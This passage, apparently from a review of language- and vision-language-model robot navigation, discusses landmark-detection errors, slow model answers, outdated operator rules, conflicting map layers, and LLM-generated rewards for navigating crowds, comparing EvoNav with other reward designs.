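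VLMs also make mistakes when locating landmarks. Weerakoon and colleagues tested three VLMs on 250 images, and the best, GPT-4o, had an F-score of 0.64, where 1 would mean no missed or false detections. BehAV queries the VLM repeatedly as the robot moves, so a later query may correct an earlier mistake, but the paper includes no measurement of how often this happens.

When places have registered names, the model doesn't have to locate them in an image, but it can still pick the wrong name. Twelve of the 40 wrong files in the Nav2 tests had an error in the destinations or their order.

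### Slow answers and outdated rules

A large VLM takes seconds to answer. BehAV needs about six seconds to locate a landmark, and Language as Cost takes about four for each hazard assessment. NavPatch queries its VLM every five seconds, and at full speed its robot can travel 4 m between queries.

The usual remedy is to have a faster vision model keep locating the things the VLM has already named. BehAV updates its map this way about nine times a second. Cho and colleagues tested the remedy by retraining RECAST without it, using only the older image that the VLM had judged. Success in simulation fell from 77.6% to 65.9%, and the collision rate rose from 22.4% to 32.9%.

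Like VoxPoser's stored code, this method updates the positions of known things but can't assess new ones. Old labels can also cause errors. After an object left the view, NavPatch's detector sometimes applied the object's label to an unrelated part of the image. NavPatch deletes a correction after 20 seconds without new evidence, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this limit separately.

Rules from people can also become outdated. Chae and colleagues distinguish between single-mission, time-limited, and permanent rules. A new mission cancels only the first kind. If the new mission requires the robot to pass through a zone that is still closed, the software rejects the whole request. These rules passed all the software checks, and in one simulated run the robot rerouted through a zone when the restriction expired.

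Automatic cancellation also carries a risk, because an operator who says "avoid Zone A" may assume that the ban still applies when they later send the robot on another errand.

### Layers that conflict

A system that always keeps the highest cost for each cell can't plan a path through a curtain, because the laser scanner marks the curtain as an obstacle. NORM-Nav lets the instruction override the scanner, which helped it succeed on 80% of the tasks with passable obstacles. However, its formula resets every cell in the curtain's rectangle to ordinary ground, so cells occupied by a person standing just behind the curtain could become passable too. Huo and colleagues don't report testing this case.

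NavPatch is more conservative. A REMOVE correction can't open a wall on the stored map, and ADD and EXTEND take priority where corrections overlap. Sun and colleagues didn't test this priority rule on its own.

In RECAST, the penalties around two obstacles can close a gap that the robot could fit through. Raising the scores in gaps that the vision-language model judged passable increased the success rate in simulation from 74.1% to 77.6%, with no change in the collision rate.

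Contradictory instructions are easier to catch before they reach the map. In the Nav2 tests, Qwen3.5-9B recognised all 100 contradictory commands. Llama 3.1-8B recognised 45, but the system rejected 96. A contradictory command can get through if the model drops one of the two conflicting requests, because the file then looks consistent.

The route planner and the controller that steers the robot through the next few metres can also use different maps. Chae and colleagues add their rules only to the route planner's map, so a robot could enter a forbidden zone while swerving around a person. Nav2 recommends adding forbidden zones to both maps, but Chae and colleagues didn't test this.

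### Rewards for moving through crowds

Language models can also write rewards to train a navigation policy. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot crossing a 12 m square with up to 20 people. It first checks whether a reward ranks recorded journeys sensibly, with success above progress and progress above collision. It then trains small policies briefly before running full training. This takes less computation than Eureka's full training runs.

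The table shows results with people who vary in speed and size and sometimes change direction. The human-written reward comes from CrowdNav++, an existing navigation method, and all four policies have the same design. The last column gives the share of time the robot spent in places where people were about to walk.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time in people's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
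| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's policy reached the goal most often and had the fewest collisions, but it got in people's way almost twice as much as the policy trained with the human-written reward. The difference was larger when people behaved more predictably, at 8.9% for EvoNav's policy and 3.1% for the other. Zhao and colleagues say the generated rewards encourage the robot to keep farther from groups of people, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

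The simulated people avoided each other but never reacted to the robot. Real pedestrians might prevent some collisions by stepping aside, or they might stop abruptly when a robot cuts across their path. Zhao and colleagues did not test the policy on a physical robot.
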